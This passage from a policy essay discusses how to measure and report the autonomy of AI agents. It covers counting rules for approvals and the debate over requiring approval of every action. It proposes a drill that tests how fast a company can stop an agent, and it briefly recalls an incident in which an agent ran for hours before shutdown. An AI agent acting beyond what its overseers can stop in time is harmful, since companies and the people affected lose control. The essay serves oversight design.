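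The November scheme is the better starting point for measuring authority because it names the decisions and tests the people who make them. But neither proposal has a rule for counting batch approvals or standing rules. A company could list training runs as reserved for people while one manager approves a month of them with a single click. A list of reserved decisions also needs the same counting rule as any other figure, and its terms have to be specific. If "deployment" means only public release, giving a model to 5,000 employees may not be on the list.

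Secrecy limits both schemes. Chan and colleagues rate information about AI's role in high-stakes decisions as highly sensitive and suggest that governments collect it confidentially, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. Such totals could hide the most important case, a single company where agents make many of these decisions. If agents made none of the decisions at four companies and half at a fifth, the average across the companies would be 10%. Someone with access to each company's figures therefore has to check them. Pistillo and colleagues want independent assessors or government staff to do this, and Chan and colleagues suggest that third parties corroborate the results.

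### Should every action need approval?

Even with better reporting, governments would still have to decide what to require of companies. In its February study, Anthropic advised them not to require approval of every action, because such rules would cause friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits". It recommended focusing on whether people can effectively monitor agents and intervene. Its main evidence is that experienced Claude Code users shift from approving actions to interrupting the agent.

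This conclusion is largely right, although Anthropic has an interest in it because it sells agents that are more useful when they need fewer approvals. Only 13.6% of testers in Anthropic's coding study refused the dangerous command, so if a law required approval prompts everywhere, people would mostly click to approve. Narayanan and Kapoor, who don't sell agents, reach the same view.

The evidence for the alternative is weaker, since interrupting more often doesn't show that users interrupt at the right moments. Anthropic also notes that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test and compare the results before releasing them. In fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it, people may be slower to stop approving each action, or may do so differently. Payments are even harder to supervise after the fact, because people can't use a test run to catch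 a wrong account before the money is sent.

Someone also has to test a company's claim that it can intervene. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) draws on earlier work that distinguishes control, which includes the capacity to stop or constrain an action, from oversight, which may be observation whether or not anyone intervenes afterward. By that distinction, a dashboard gives a company oversight, but the company has control only if someone watching the dashboard can stop the agent in time.

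A company can run a drill to find out how quickly it stops an agent. It plants an action that looks harmful but does no damage, without telling the people on duty, and records when the alert arrives, when someone opens it and when the agent stops. It then counts the actions that took effect before the agent stopped and how many of them it could reverse. In the OpenAI incident described earlier, the agent may have run for as long as 2.8 hours before the shutdown. An invoice agent making 20 payments a minute could make more than 3,300 in that time. The company should repeat the drill at a busy hour and with several alerts at once, because a team that handles one alert well may not be able to handle fifty.

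A sensible rule would not require approval for most actions, but it would require the company to pass the drill and to limit the damage an agent could do before anyone stops it. A person would still have to approve decisions beforehand if nobody could reverse them or if their harm would come too quickly to stop. The list of such decisions would be short enough for people to read each proposal, and planted errors would show whether they do. Anthropic advises against requiring approval for every action, which is compatible with a short list like the one Pistillo and colleagues propose.

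### A minimum statement

Any published figure for AI autonomy should come with the seven items below. The last column shows them for the original invoice log, with invented test results.

| Item | What to state | The invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | What counts as one, and whether reading counts | One action, including reads |
| Denominator | The total that the share is out of, and the dates | All 30,000 actions the agent took in October |
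| Counting rule | Which approvals count, and when they must come | A person approved the action, its task or its batch before it took effect. Standing rules and automated approval don't count |
| Evidence of review | The results of any tests, or "untested" | The clerk caught 57 of 60 planted errors. The manager's batch approvals are untested |
| Weights | How much each unit counts, and who decided | Every action counts once |
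| Exclusions | What the records miss or the company left out | Work that staff did without the agent, and actions by suppliers' agents |
| Result under another rule | The same data, counted differently | 40% under the rule above, 70% if untested batch approvals don't count, and 1% if the unit is the task |

In a press release, the company could shorten this to: "In October, 40% of our invoice agent's 30,000 actions took effect without a person approving the action, its task or its batch. The figure is 70% if we don't count batch approvals, which we haven't tested, and 1% if we count tasks instead of actions." The full table can go in a note.

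The alternative result should be the one most likely to change a reader's mind. A company could meet the requirement by reporting 1% of tasks and adding that the figure is also 1% for tasks above €500, but readers would learn little from the second figure. The company should also publish the number of actions and tasks under each form of authorization, which takes only four rows for the invoice agent, so that outsiders who think another rule is fairer can apply it themselves.

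A company comparing its figure with last year's should also state how much of the difference is due to changes in permissions and how much to changes in the mix of work. If two companies' figures use different units, denominators or counting rules, nobody should rank them until one or both companies have recalculated so that the methods match.
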